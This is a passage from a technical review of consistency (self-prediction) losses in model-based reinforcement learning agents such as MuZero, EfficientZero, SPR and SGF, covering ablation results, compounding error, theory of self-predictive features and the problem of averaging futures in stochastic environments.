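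The predictor, P2, also lets the loss reach its minimum when the states don't match. It acts only on the unrolled side, so it can translate between two sets of coordinates. Suppose an unrolled state has the projection (1, 0) and the corresponding encoded state has (0, 1). If P2 swaps the two entries, the loss is at its minimum even though the states are very different. This resembles the rotated coordinates that Tian, Zhang and colleagues found in linear control. The search doesn't use P2, so it would work with the untranslated states. The loss therefore allows, at least in principle, the two separate regions of latent space that de Vries and colleagues saw in plain MuZero.

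A consistency loss computed on projected latents can't penalize differences that the projector removes. SPR partly addresses this by using the first layer of its value network as the projector, P1, so the differences that P1 removes can't affect the value either. *Squeezing More from the Stream* describes the same sharing as optional, and EfficientZero has a separate projector.

TD-MPC and TCRL omit the projector, which is simpler, but removing it from SPR reduced the median score from 0.415 to 0.171. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest two reasons. The convolutional encoder has only about 80,000 of the network's three to four million weights, so without the shared projector the loss trains a small part of the network. The loss also forces the encoder to ignore image shifts early in the network, where that may be undesirable. TCRL does well without a projector, but mostly on tasks where the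 observations are lists of joint angles and speeds, so the SPR result may not apply there.

### What a small loss guarantees

The effect of a small loss is clearest for the squared distance without a projector. Suppose training brings the average of ‖z_t^k − z_(t+k)^0‖² over the replay buffer down to 0.01 at every depth from 1 to 5. Unrolled states are then close to encoded ones on average, for up to five steps along action sequences the agent has taken. By Markov's inequality, the distance exceeds 0.5 in at most 4 per cent of the recorded cases.

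Those 4 per cent may be the important ones. The error bound for repeated steps depends on e, the largest one-step error on the path, but the loss controls only the average error. In Breakout, a model could predict the ball's flight very well and still be wrong each time the ball barely touches the edge of the paddle. These moments are rare in the data, so they add little to the loss, but the rest of the game depends on them.

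A loss of 0.01 is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the latent states. If they were ten times smaller, equally good predictions would give a loss of 0.0001. With a projector and a predictor, a small loss guarantees even less. It ensures only that the unrolled state contains enough information for P2 to predict the direction of the target's projection.

The loss has no direct influence beyond depth K. A similar limit applies to EfficientZero's value prefix, which comes from a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step. Training never runs this network for more than five steps, but the search tree can go deeper, so Ye and colleagues reset the memory after every five steps of the search. They don't reset the latent state, which would require a new observation.

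The loss doesn't cover untried actions either, because the agent has no observation of where they lead. EfficientZero runs fresh searches on stored positions for 99 per cent of its policy targets. These searches update the policy and value targets for old games, but they can't produce the screen that would have followed a different move.

A small loss doesn't imply a small Lipschitz constant either. Suppose every recorded situation has a latent state whose second entry is 0, and g predicts the first entry perfectly but multiplies the second by 10. The loss is zero at all five depths, but L is at least 10. If an unfamiliar action during the search disturbs the second entry by 0.001, the disturbance grows to 1 after three more steps.

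In practice, g makes small errors in many directions, and the loss penalises those that grow within five steps. An error that arose at depth 1 and was multiplied by 10 at each step would be 10,000 times as large by depth 5, and training would soon correct it. Slow growth is harder to detect, because the bounds for L = 0.9 and L = 1.1 are not far apart until well beyond depth 5. Within five steps, such a difference in L has nearly the same effect on the loss as a moderate difference in one-step accuracy.

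A consistency loss doesn't make the predicted values correct. It doesn't limit how steep the value function f is, so two close latent states can still get very different values. Even if the unrolled state matches the encoded state perfectly, f's own errors remain. If f gives 5 for an encoded position that is really worth 8, it also gives 5 for the matching unrolled state.

Planners that measure the distance to a goal have the same problem with their cost function, which *CARE-WM* treats as a separate failure from prediction error. Zhao and colleagues doubted that prediction error on held-out data reflects how well a model supports planning, so they judged their models by planning results. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) supports that choice for latent planners that work from images, finding that gains in planning correlated more closely with a measure based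 on the model's decisions, computed on a fixed set of plans with real outcomes, than with prediction error.

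## What removing or adding the loss does to performance

A low consistency loss doesn't guarantee good planning, so the case for including the loss rests largely on performance scores. The best-known evidence is an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove one component from a system, retrain the rest and measure how much worse it performs. Ye and colleagues ablated each of EfficientZero's three main additions to MuZero: the consistency loss, the value prefix and an off-policy correction. The correction calculates value targets for old games using fewer of the recorded rewards, because they came from an outdated policy, and estimates the remainder with a new search.

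The table gives each version's scores on Atari 100k, on the usual scale from random play (0) to human play (1).

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| Without the off-policy correction | 1.475 | 0.836 |
| Without the value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| Plain MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |

Removing the consistency loss lowered scores by far the most, cutting the mean by 55 per cent and the median by 69 per cent. The plain MuZero in the last row is the group's own implementation, with the same settings as EfficientZero.

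A few games have a large influence on the mean. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and a human earns 30.5, so EfficientZero's 414.1 points give it a human-normalized score of 14.3. Breakout, Boxing, Demon Attack and Asterix account for about 60 per cent of the gap between the means with and without the loss. But the full agent did better in 21 of the 26 games. All versions scored 21.8 in Freeway. The agent without the loss scored higher in Alien (961 to 809) and very slightly higher in Battle Zone, Chopper Command and Private Eye. Neither version learned to play Private Eye, where both scored about 100 and a human scores almost 70,000.

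The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The main results come from only three training runs per game, and the paper gives two different sets of scores for the agent without the loss. This agent scores 237.4 in Breakout and −1.5 in Pong in the comparison of all 26 games, but 12.0 and −8.5 in a second comparison of eight games. The full agent's scores also differ, with 25,558 in Asterix in one comparison and 6,219 in the other, so these are probably different sets of runs. Using the lower scores for the agent without the loss would reduce its 26-game mean from 0.881 to about 0.56, the same as plain MuZero. However, the agent without the loss does worse in all eight games in both comparisons.

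The second comparison controlled for data augmentation. EfficientZero's consistency component also augments the images, which can speed up learning by itself, so the gain might not have come from the loss. When Ye and colleagues kept the loss but removed the augmentation, scores fell somewhat in six games and rose a lot in two, Asterix and Up N Down. Removing the whole component lowered scores much more in nearly every game, so the augmentation explains little of the gain in this agent.

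### Removing a part and adding it are different tests

The three removals lowered the mean by 1.06, 0.46 and 0.47, a total of 1.99, but EfficientZero beats plain MuZero by only 1.38. At least some of the parts must therefore improve the score more in combination than alone.

The design suggests why. The value prefix network reads the unrolled states, and the off-policy correction takes part of its value targets from searches inside the learned model. Both probably work better when the model is good, so removing the consistency loss also harms these other components. The performance drop measured in the ablation includes that harm as well as the direct effect of removing the loss.

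The loss adds 1.06 to the score of an agent that already has the other two parts. Those two parts together raised plain MuZero from 0.562 to 0.881. Ye and colleagues did not report a version with the loss alone, so their results don't show how much it would add to plain MuZero.

### Adding the loss to plain MuZero

That version comes from Popovici's (2025) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero*, which added EfficientZero's consistency loss to a plain MuZero agent and changed nothing else. The loss covered five unrolled steps and had a weight of 2, as in EfficientZero, but Popovici did not augment the images. Each agent trained for about 100,000 steps. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

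| Game | Runs | MuZero | MuZero with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10 | 7.4 (2.9 to 12.1) | 12.1 (6.5 to 16.8) |
| Breakout | 5 | 65.8 (43.4 to 101.4) | 87.6 (70.5 to 104.7) |
| Ms. Pacman | 5 | 923 (786 to 1,043) | 649 (547 to 766) |

The loss raised the average score in Pong and Breakout, but the intervals overlap in both games. In Ms. Pacman it lowered the score by 30 per cent and the intervals don't overlap, which makes this the clearest of the three results. The Breakout gain is probably larger than the difference in means, because one baseline run reached 134.6 while the other four scored between 35 and 55. All five runs with the loss beat those four.

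Popovici also estimated how often a run with the loss would beat a run without it. The estimate over the three games was 58 per cent, with an interval from 40 to 77 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected if the loss had no effect.

The thesis also varied the weight of the loss in Pong, with ten runs for each setting. The baseline without the loss is the 7.4 in the table above.

| Weight | Mean score | Worst run | Best run |
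|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 | −18.2 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 9.0 | −13.0 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 12.1 | −6.9 | 20.4 |
| 4 | 3.7 | −20.4 | 18.7 |
| 8 | 11.7 | −17.1 | 20.5 |
| 16 | 0.2 | −21.0 | 20.0 |

Popovici takes the two peaks as a sign that the loss interacts with the rest of the algorithm in complex ways. Noise could explain much of the pattern, though, because the drop from weight 2 to weight 4 is only about 1.6 times its standard error. At a weight of 16, three of the ten runs lost almost every point, which looks more like real harm from the loss. The best weights didn't transfer between games. A weight of 8 did well in Pong, but in Breakout it averaged 52.5, below the baseline. In Ms. Pacman it did slightly better than a weight of 2 but still scored below the agent without the loss.

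Popovici's plain MuZero scored 7.4 in Pong, whereas Ye and colleagues' scored −6.7. This 14-point gap between the baselines is about three times the gain from adding the loss. The network designs are mostly the same, but Popovici used a different optimiser and normalised activations differently. Either choice may matter more than the consistency loss in this game. A weak baseline also leaves more room for any addition to help, which may be one reason the loss looks so important in EfficientZero.

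Popovici suggests that the loss works in visually simple games such as Pong and fails in complex ones such as Ms. Pacman, where the agent has to keep track of walls and several ghosts. Three games are too few to test this, and EfficientZero's ablation does not support it well. Removing the loss from EfficientZero lowered its Ms. Pacman score from 1,281 to 1,090. But the full EfficientZero was hardly better at this game than plain MuZero, which scored 1,266.

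### Small control tasks

De Vries and colleagues tested their squared-distance loss on two small tasks. In CartPole, they counted a run as a success only if the agent balanced the pole for 500 steps in all ten test episodes. AlphaZero, which has a perfect model, always succeeded, and plain MuZero succeeded about 75 per cent of the time. The two agents differ mainly in that MuZero must learn its model, so learning it probably caused the failures. Adding the loss did not reduce MuZero's failures at any of three weights, and the success rate dipped at the middle weight. The success rates are averages over training unroll lengths of 1, 5 and 10 and two sizes of latent state, so a benefit in one setting could go unnoticed.

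In MountainCar, the consistency loss made MuZero learn faster across ten repetitions, but agents with and without it performed equally well in the end. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the rewards explain the difference from CartPole. CartPole gives a reward at every step, so the networks soon learn something useful from MuZero's own losses. In MountainCar, the agent learns almost nothing from the reward until it first reaches the top of the hill, while the consistency loss lets it learn from every step.

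In *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Internal State Representations through Self-Supervision*, Scholz, Weber and colleagues (2021) aimed to reduce compounding error. They argued that predictions beyond the training unroll length might get worse more slowly if unrolled states looked like encoded ones. They added a squared-distance consistency loss, a loss for reconstructing the observation from the unrolled state, or both. The table shows average scores over 32 runs in CartPole, where the maximum is 500, and 25 runs in Lunar Lander, where a crash is penalized 100 points.

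| Added loss | CartPole | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| None | 281 | −35 |
| Consistency | 296 | 32 |
| Reconstruction | 376 | 43 |
| Both | 411 | 100 |

The standard deviations are between 93 and 175 points. If most of that spread is between runs, the gain from the consistency loss is about twice its standard error in Lunar Lander and about a third of its standard error in CartPole. So CartPole again shows no clear benefit. Scholz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the experiments to check whether the latent states became more consistent, and they leave the effect on deep planning to future work.

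Reconstruction did better than consistency here, but in Popovici's Atari experiments reconstruction gave almost no gain in Pong and lowered the score in the other two games. Observation size may explain the difference. A CartPole observation has four numbers and a Lunar Lander observation has eight, all of them relevant, so a model loses little by predicting them. An Atari observation has more than 100,000 pixel values, most of which don't affect the choice of action.

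Hansen and colleagues compared four versions of TD-MPC on 15 simulated control tasks, with five runs per task. One version learned only from rewards and values. The others each added observation reconstruction, a loss like EfficientZero's with a projector and predictor, or TD-MPC's own squared distance between latent states. All three additions improved the average learning curve, and the squared distance gave the most consistent results across tasks. They raised the weight of the EfficientZero-style loss from 2 to 100 because the higher weight worked slightly better, which is further evidence that a weight that suits one agent may not suit another.

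TD-MPC plans five steps ahead and trains on unrolls of the same length. The gain from the consistency loss therefore can't come from better predictions beyond the training unroll length, but it could come from less compounding error within those five steps.

### A world model without tree search

The most dramatic ablation comes from SGF, the world model in *Simple, Good, Fast* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2025). SGF trains a policy on sequences that the model generates, so the model's errors also affect what the policy learns. SGF does not search when it acts.

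Its consistency loss works differently from EfficientZero's. The encoder turns an observation into a latent state, a projector turns the state into an embedding, and a predictor uses the embedding and the action to predict the next embedding. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual next embeddings. Two further terms prevent collapse by keeping the entries of the embedding spread out and uncorrelated. A separate dynamics network predicts latent states, and its transition loss does not change the encoder. The consistency loss can therefore improve long predictions only indirectly, by giving the dynamics network a latent space that is easier to predict.

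Setting the weight of this loss to zero had the following effect on five Atari games.

| Game | SGF | Without the consistency loss | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 83.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Breakout | 50.7 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| Kung Fu Master | 20,170 | 17,009 | 259 |
| Ms. Pacman | 1,357 | 754 | 307 |
| Pong | 12.6 | −20.6 | −20.7 |

Without the loss, the agent did no better than random play in Boxing and Pong. Robine and colleagues plotted the latent states of a Pong episode and found that, without the loss, the states formed shapeless clusters, which they consider harder to predict. Performance in Kung Fu Master fell by only 16 per cent, well within the variation between SGF's runs in that game.

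Removing the consistency loss from SGF is a harsher test than removing it from a MuZero-style agent, because MuZero's encoder also learns from the value and policy losses. Without the consistency loss, SGF's encoder can learn which features of the screen matter only from the reward and end-of-game predictions. Its only other training signal is the two terms that prevent collapse.

Data augmentation also mattered far more in SGF than in EfficientZero. Without it, SGF scored −20.6 in Pong and 1.6 in Boxing. Robine and colleagues use it partly to make the policy less sensitive to model errors, so removing it affects the policy as well as the consistency loss.

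Three of the Atari games appear in all three sets of experiments. Each cell gives the score without the loss, then with it. The EfficientZero scores come from the 26-game comparison.

| Game | EfficientZero | Plain MuZero | SGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −1.5 → 20.1 | 7.4 → 12.1 | −20.6 → 12.6 |
| Breakout | 237 → 414 | 66 → 88 | 6 → 51 |
| Ms. Pacman | 1,090 → 1,281 | 923 → 649 | 754 → 1,357 |

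The loss helped in eight of the nine cases, all except the plain MuZero agent. In Pong, the loss helped more when the agent did worse without it, partly because no agent can score more than 21. The agents differ in so many other ways that we can't tell from the table which difference matters.

### Scarce data and sparse rewards

One explanation is that the loss mainly helps when data is scarce. The Atari experiments all used about 100,000 steps, so they don't test whether the benefit fades with more data. In MountainCar, the loss sped up learning without changing the final result, which gives the explanation some support. Ye and colleagues report that the loss also speeds up training when data is plentiful. However, in Popovici's Breakout runs, the agents with and without the loss performed about equally until the last quarter of training. In Ms. Pacman, the harm also appeared late. If the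 loss mainly made up for a lack of data, its effect should have been largest at the start.

The other explanation is that the loss helps when rewards are sparse, and the evidence for this is also mixed. The contrast between MountainCar and CartPole fits it, and so does the harm in Ms. Pacman, where the agent earns points almost constantly by eating pellets. Lunar Lander and Qbert don't fit. The loss seemed to help in Lunar Lander, even though the game rewards the agent at every step for approaching the landing pad. Ye and colleagues class Qbert as a game with dense rewards, yet removing the loss from EfficientZero cut its Qbert score by 61 per cent, from 13,782 to 5,341.

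A consistency loss may also fail to improve performance when rewards are very sparse. In Private Eye, EfficientZero scored about 100 with or without it. The loss can help an agent predict what its actions lead to, but the agent still has to find a reward before it can learn which outcomes are worth pursuing.

A higher score is also weak evidence that the loss limits compounding error, because the loss can help an agent that never plans. SPR doesn't plan, but it scored higher with such a loss, which only improves its encoder. EfficientZero trains its encoder the same way and also plans with its model, so its score alone can't show how much of the gain comes from better features and how much from more accurate planning.

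## Whether the gain comes from more accurate unrolling

The consistency loss may raise scores by making unrolled states more accurate, so that the search computes better values and the agent plays better moves and learns from better targets. Or it may give the encoder more to learn from, which would give the agent better features from every observation and raise scores even without search.

The two explanations predict different curves of value error against unroll depth. If the consistency loss helps by making unrolling more accurate, agents trained with and without it should have similar errors at depth 0, and the gap should grow with depth. Removing search should then also remove the gain. If the loss helps by improving the encoder, the agent trained with it should already be more accurate at depth 0, and most of the gain should remain without search. Both explanations can be partly right.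 Hamrick and colleagues found that deep search at test time adds little in most tasks, but more accurate unrolling could still help because MuZero also searches to produce its training targets.

### Tests of the unrolled states

To find out why EfficientZero did so badly without its consistency loss, Ye and colleagues froze the weights of agents trained with and without the loss, then used a decoder that mirrored the encoder to recover observations from latent states. The decoder reproduced the current screen well for both agents. For states one to five steps ahead, it recovered the basic picture only for the agent trained with the loss.

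Ye and colleagues conclude that without the loss, encoded and unrolled states follow different distributions. This is a weaker claim than that the unrolled states are wrong. They describe the decoder as a map from encoded states back to observations. If trained only on encoded states, it would fail on unrolled states in an unfamiliar region of latent space, even if those states still held all the information and the prediction network f still predicted the right values from them. The two separate paths in MountainCar are an example of this. The evidence consists of pictures without error measurements, and it stops at five steps, the unroll length used in training.

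The test counts slightly against the encoder explanation, because the encoder trained without the loss kept enough information to redraw the screen. But a deep decoder can extract information that may be hard for f to use.

De Vries and colleagues came closer to testing unrolling directly in an experiment on MountainCar. They let trained agents see the real state only every x steps, so the agents had to rely on predicted states in between. They compared plain MuZero, MuZero with a consistency loss and MuZero with a reconstruction loss, each with a latent state of four or eight entries. Beyond x = 10, performance got worse for every agent except the one with the consistency loss and four entries, which kept solving the task up to x = 200. Episodes last at most 200 steps, so at x = 200 this agent acted on its first observation alone.

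The encoder runs only once in such an episode, so better encoding of each new screen can't explain the result. The encoder could still have helped by giving g coordinates that are easy to predict. The main weakness is that the curves come from a single repetition, and de Vries and colleagues report strong variation between runs. The agent with the same loss and eight entries did not last 200 steps. MountainCar is also an easy case for long unrolls because position and velocity determine everything that follows.

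### The same loss without search

SPR never plans, so its gains can't come from a more accurate search. Schwarzer and colleagues used Atari 100k to compare versions that predict different numbers of steps ahead. All the versions in the table use image augmentation.

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent, no consistency loss | 0.480 | 0.346 |
| Loss without a dynamics network | 0.507 | 0.271 |
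| One step | 0.570 | 0.301 |
| Five steps | 0.704 | 0.415 |

The five-step loss raised the mean by 47 per cent in an agent that doesn't plan, which is the clearest support for the encoder explanation. That agent's mean also rises with the number of predicted steps, so better results from longer training unrolls are not evidence of better planning. The medians show a less clear pattern, and Schwarzer and colleagues warn that a handful of games usually determines them.

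In EfficientZero, the consistency loss more than doubled the mean score. The extra gain could come from search, but the two agents also differ in their networks and learning algorithms, so comparing them can't show whether it does.

A loss of this kind can also hurt an agent that does no search. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a one-step version to a model-free agent and reports that it was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The paper conjectures that the loss helps the value network keep information when the reward signal is uninformative. The drop Popovici measured in Ms. Pacman therefore need not mean that the loss made MuZero's unrolling worse.

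With TCRL, Zhao and colleagues tested the model and the encoder separately. In one experiment, a planner chose actions using only the latent model and its predicted rewards, with no policy or value network. It matched or beat two ensembles of models that predict observations on eight simulated control tasks, including Dog Walk, which has 38 action variables, so the latent model must have been accurate enough to plan with. Zhao and colleagues also plotted predictions up to 150 steps ahead in Quadruped Walk. The latent states changed more smoothly than the robot's physical readings, which jump when a foot hits the ground, and they looked easier to predict. The plots show two sampled dimensions per model and give no average error.

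In a second experiment, a model-free algorithm learned a policy and a value function from the latent states, and the agent acted without planning. This agent beat SAC, a strong model-free agent that takes the physical state as input, by a large margin on the Humanoid and Dog tasks. It also performed about as well as TD-MPC, which plans before every action. TCRL's learning algorithm differs from SAC's, so the latent states may not account for the whole gap between them.

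Zhao and colleagues then tried three ways of using the model in this agent. Computing value targets from short predicted rollouts and training the policy with gradients passed through the model both lowered performance. The researchers "fail to observe strong benefits" from using the model to learn the policy or value function. Planning before each action helped on Acrobot Swingup and Dog Run, where the agent beat both TD-MPC and the version without planning. Apart from the gains on those two tasks, these results are what the encoder explanation predicts. However, none of these tests compares TCRL with and without its consistency loss.

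### Clearer pictures without much higher scores

Guei and colleagues trained MuZero, an agent that plans, on Go and Breakout with the consistency loss weighted at 0 or 1 and the decoder's reconstruction loss at four different weights. They report the Go results as Elo ratings from 200 games against a baseline whose rating is fixed at 1,000.

| Decoder weight (Go) | Without consistency loss | With it |
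|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,131 | 965 |
| 0.5 | 919 | 1,035 |
| 1 | 1,089 | 977 |
| 2 | 947 | 1,040 |

For Breakout, it gives average game scores.

| Decoder weight (Breakout) | Without consistency loss | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 351 | 384 |
| 15 | 351 | 382 |
| 25 | 331 | 359 |
| 35 | 367 | 359 |

Guei and colleagues see no clear trend in either game. In Go, the consistency loss lowers the rating in two rows and raises it in the other two, and the average is 1,021 without it and 1,004 with it. Chance over 200 games produces an error of only about 25 points, so most of the 200-point spread must come from differences between the trained models. In Breakout, the loss raises the score in three of four rows and by 6 per cent on average, compared with 75 per cent in EfficientZero's Breakout ablation.

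In Breakout, pictures decoded from the latent states were markedly clearer with the loss, while in Go the loss made almost no difference to them. The pictures come from encoded states, before any unrolling, so they show an effect on the encoder. This visibly better encoder brought at most a small gain in score.

Two features of the experiment may have hidden a larger gain. Every model had a reconstruction loss, which gives the encoder and g a detailed target. The agents also probably trained on much more play than the two hours that Atari 100k allows.

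### Unfamiliar levels and unfamiliar tasks

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021) comes closest to separating the two explanations. It compares MuZero with a Q-learning agent that has the same network design and replay method but doesn't search. One version of this agent also learned a five-step model like MuZero's, only as extra training for its features. The comparison used Procgen, a set of 16 games with program-generated levels, so agents can train on some levels and be tested on others.

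They added three kinds of loss to MuZero, namely SPR's consistency loss, an image reconstruction loss, and a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss trains the predicted state to match the real next state better than it matches other states. The table gives average normalised scores after training on 500 levels.

| Agent | Searches | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | 0.51 | 0.36 |
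| Q-learning + model | no | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Q-learning + model + reconstruction | no | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| MuZero | yes | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| MuZero + reconstruction | yes | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| MuZero + contrastive loss | yes | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| MuZero + SPR's loss | yes | 0.79 | 0.64 |

On new levels, reconstruction added 0.09 without search and 0.07 with it. If its main benefit were more accurate planning, the gain should have been larger in the agent that plans. Most results come from three runs and some of the ranges overlap, so the two gains are best treated as roughly equal. Making the same comparison for the consistency loss would require a Q-learning agent with SPR's loss, and Anand and colleagues did not train one.

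They do attribute part of the gain to unrolling. They report that MuZero did far worse than Q-learning in a few games and improved dramatically with reconstruction, and they infer that a poor model had let errors compound during planning. The final scores support this less strongly than the wording suggests. On new levels, MuZero clearly trails plain Q-learning only in Fruitbot. These are the scores on new levels for four of the games:

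| Game | Q-learning | Q-learning + model | MuZero | MuZero + reconstruction | MuZero + SPR's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Chaser | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| Plunder | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Dodgeball | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

Chaser is a good test because Anand and colleagues also decoded its latent states. With reconstruction, the model kept track of the player's character five steps ahead, whereas plain MuZero had precise information only about the current step, yet both scored 0.24. Either the character's position was not what limited the search, or the errors that mattered were in things not visible in the decoded images. SPR's loss raised the score to 0.89, but there are no decoded images for that agent.

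Chaser and Plunder together account for nearly two thirds of the average gain from SPR's loss. The loss also lowered the score in five of the 16 games, with the largest drop in Dodgeball.

The gain was larger on new levels than on training levels, and it depended on variety in the data. With 10 training levels, SPR's loss raised the score on new levels from 0.07 to 0.09, and with 100 levels from 0.29 to 0.40. The larger gain on new levels fits both explanations, because an encoder that ignores a new background would help there, and so would a dynamics network that still predicts correctly.

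The benefit did not carry over to new tasks. On a benchmark where a robot arm trains on ten tasks and is then tested on others, MuZero succeeded in 26.5 per cent of attempts at the new tasks without further training, and in 17.8 per cent when SPR's loss was added. After further training on the new tasks, it succeeded in 94.1 per cent of attempts without the loss and 51.3 per cent with it. The loss also lowered success on the original tasks, from 97.6 to 82.5 per cent, so it seems to have interfered with learning in general.

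### What the loss teaches an encoder

In agents that don't plan, researchers usually call such a loss self-prediction. It is not obvious why it should improve an encoder, because the target is the encoder's own output and nothing forces that output to describe the game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, says that self-prediction uses no extra information from the environment. This seems to contradict Ye and colleagues, who value the loss for its rich signal. The target does depend on the next observation, but only on the parts that the encoder already represents.

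Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens in a simplified setting. There are finitely many states, one fixed policy and no rewards. A matrix Φ gives each state k features, and a matrix P predicts the next features from the current ones. For consecutive states x and y, written as vectors with a single 1 in the entry for that state, the loss is the average of

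‖PᵀΦᵀx − sg(Φᵀy)‖²

If P is always the best possible predictor for the current features, its errors are uncorrelated with its inputs, as in any least-squares fit. With the stop-gradient, the updates to Φ are built only from these errors. Tang and colleagues prove that such updates can rotate the features but cannot change their lengths or the angles between them, so features that start out different stay different and the encoder can't collapse. In simulations of 100 random environments, the features started to collapse when Tang and colleagues removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor. Real agents update the encoder and predictor at the same time, so the condition on P holds only approximately.

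If moving from state x to state y is always as likely as moving from y to x, and some technical conditions hold, training pushes the encoder Φ towards the eigenvectors of the transition matrix whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. An eigenvector here is a feature whose expected next value is a fixed multiple λ, the eigenvalue, of its current value. Suppose an agent wanders between two rooms and has a 1 per cent chance of changing rooms at each step. A feature that is +1 in one room and −1 in the other has λ = 0.98, while a feature that flips sign a quarter of the time has λ = 0.5. An encoder with little capacity should therefore keep the room feature rather than the one that flips more often.

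Such features are useful for estimating values. If the reward equals a feature u with eigenvalue λ, the value of a state is

u + γλu + γ²λ²u + … = u / (1 − γλ)

With γ = 0.99, the room feature contributes about 33.6 times its size to the value, and the other feature about 2.0 times. An encoder that has learned the room therefore has the part of the state that matters most for long-term reward, and the agent can benefit without search. However, a feature with λ = −0.98, which flips sign almost every step, ranks as high as the room feature in this theory but contributes only about 0.5 times its size to the value.

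The same features are also easy to unroll. If Φ holds exactly k eigenvectors, the best P predicts their expected next values without error, and applying it repeatedly stays exact at every depth. After five steps, the expected room feature is 0.98⁵, or about 0.90, of its starting value, and applying P five times gives the same result. In this idealised case, improving the encoder and making unrolling more accurate are the same change, so measuring only the score or the unrolled states could not distinguish them.

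The assumptions are far from a real game. Moves in Breakout, for example, aren't reversible, because broken bricks don't come back. In environments with irreversible moves, Tang and colleagues found cases where training makes the features worse by their measure. Even with reversible moves, training can stop at a poor solution.

MuZero's model also depends on the chosen action, which this analysis leaves out. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal et al., 2024) compares self-prediction with and without the action as an input. With the action, the features capture each action's transition matrix instead of an average over the policy. Both versions amount to a compressed model of the dynamics, and both also correspond to modified value functions. In experiments, the two performed very similarly on many tasks, and which did better on the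 others varied by task.

*TD-JEPA* (2025) also links prediction to value. It trains a network to predict the latent states that a policy will visit, and shows that this network approximates successor features, the discounted sums of future features under that policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, applying the same weights to the successor features gives the policy's value. The agent gets this value in one calculation, without a chain of predictions in which errors could compound.

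These theories don't guarantee that self-prediction finds every feature a task needs. *When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker et al., 2024) analysed linear models with irrelevant distractions in the observations. It found that self-prediction is a helpful addition to value learning, while reconstruction can give more useful features when used alone. The linear analysis also predicted how the losses behaved in nonlinear networks. These findings agree with the Procgen results, where SPR's loss beat reconstruction in an agent that was also learning rewards, values and policies.

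*Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) studies agents that see only part of the true state. It aims for a latent state that, together with the action, predicts the average next latent state as accurately as the whole history of observations does. The paper argues that training with a stop-gradient can meet this condition without collapse, and its algorithm adds only a loss for this condition and learns no reward model. MuZero's search needs predicted rewards to add up, so any benefit of the loss in this algorithm must come from something other than such a search.

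### The missing comparison of value errors

No MuZero study appears to report value error by depth both with and without a consistency loss. Guei and colleagues measured value errors under only one setting per game, and He and colleagues tested only agents without the loss. Ye and colleagues compared value errors in the game Up N Down, but they did so to test their off-policy correction. The correction lowered the error of the value targets from 0.765 to 0.533 at the current state and from 0.636 to 0.576 when averaged over five unrolled states.

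A fair comparison needs both models to learn from the same data, because an agent with a higher score visits different states. Ye and colleagues did this for the value prefix. They collected 100,000 steps with a half-trained Pong agent, split them into training and validation sets, and trained both reward prediction methods on the same training set. The ordinary method had lower training error, but the value prefix had much lower validation error after a five-step unroll. The same procedure would work for the consistency loss, with value errors measured against real returns at depths from 0 to well beyond 5.

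Two further checks would help separate the encoder's contribution from the dynamics network's. One is to stop the loss's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the loss can improve only g. Any remaining gain would have to come from unrolling. The other is a linear probe, which *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) applies to robot-control agents. The paper freezes the networks and trains a single linear layer to predict the robot's physical state, either the current one from the latent state or the next one from a combined representation of state and action. A linear layer can recover much less than a deep decoder, so the probe better indicates what the policy and value networks can easily use.

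## Why matching latent states can mislead in random environments

Most of the experiments so far used games and simulators in which each action in a state has only one possible result. In a game with dice or shuffled cards, the same action can lead to several states. Schrittwieser (2022), in the blog post *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, points out that hidden cards or fog of war can also look like chance to the agent. A deterministic dynamics network makes one prediction for all the states that might follow, and a consistency loss compares that prediction with whichever state occurred.

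### The average of two futures

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to the latent state −1 or to +1. If g predicts ẑ, the squared consistency loss is, on average,

½(ẑ − 1)² + ½(ẑ + 1)² = ẑ² + 1

The expected squared error is smallest at ẑ = 0, the average of the two outcomes, 1 and −1. For any set of outcomes, the single prediction that minimizes this error is the mean. Now suppose the value function is V(z) = z². Both real outcomes are worth 1, so the action's expected value is 1, but the agent would rate it as worthless because the value at the predicted state is V(0) = 0.

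The value of the average latent state is guaranteed to equal the average of the outcomes' values only if V is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the latent state's entries plus a constant. For example, if V(z) = 3z + 2, the outcomes z = −1 and z = 1 have values −1 and 5. These average to 2, which equals V(0), the value of the average state. The problem therefore did not arise in the theory of Tang and colleagues, where values were weighted sums of the features.

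The loss in this example cannot fall below 1, however good the model is. A high consistency loss in a random game may therefore come from the game's randomness rather than from poor training.

The latent state 0 matches no real situation, but the agent applies g to it next. Suppose −1 and +1 both lead to 2, and g has learned this from encoded states as the rule 2z². The rule maps 0 to 0, so the second prediction is off by 2, even though the second step is deterministic. In the bound on compounding error, the one-step error e is at least 1 here, no matter how much g is trained.

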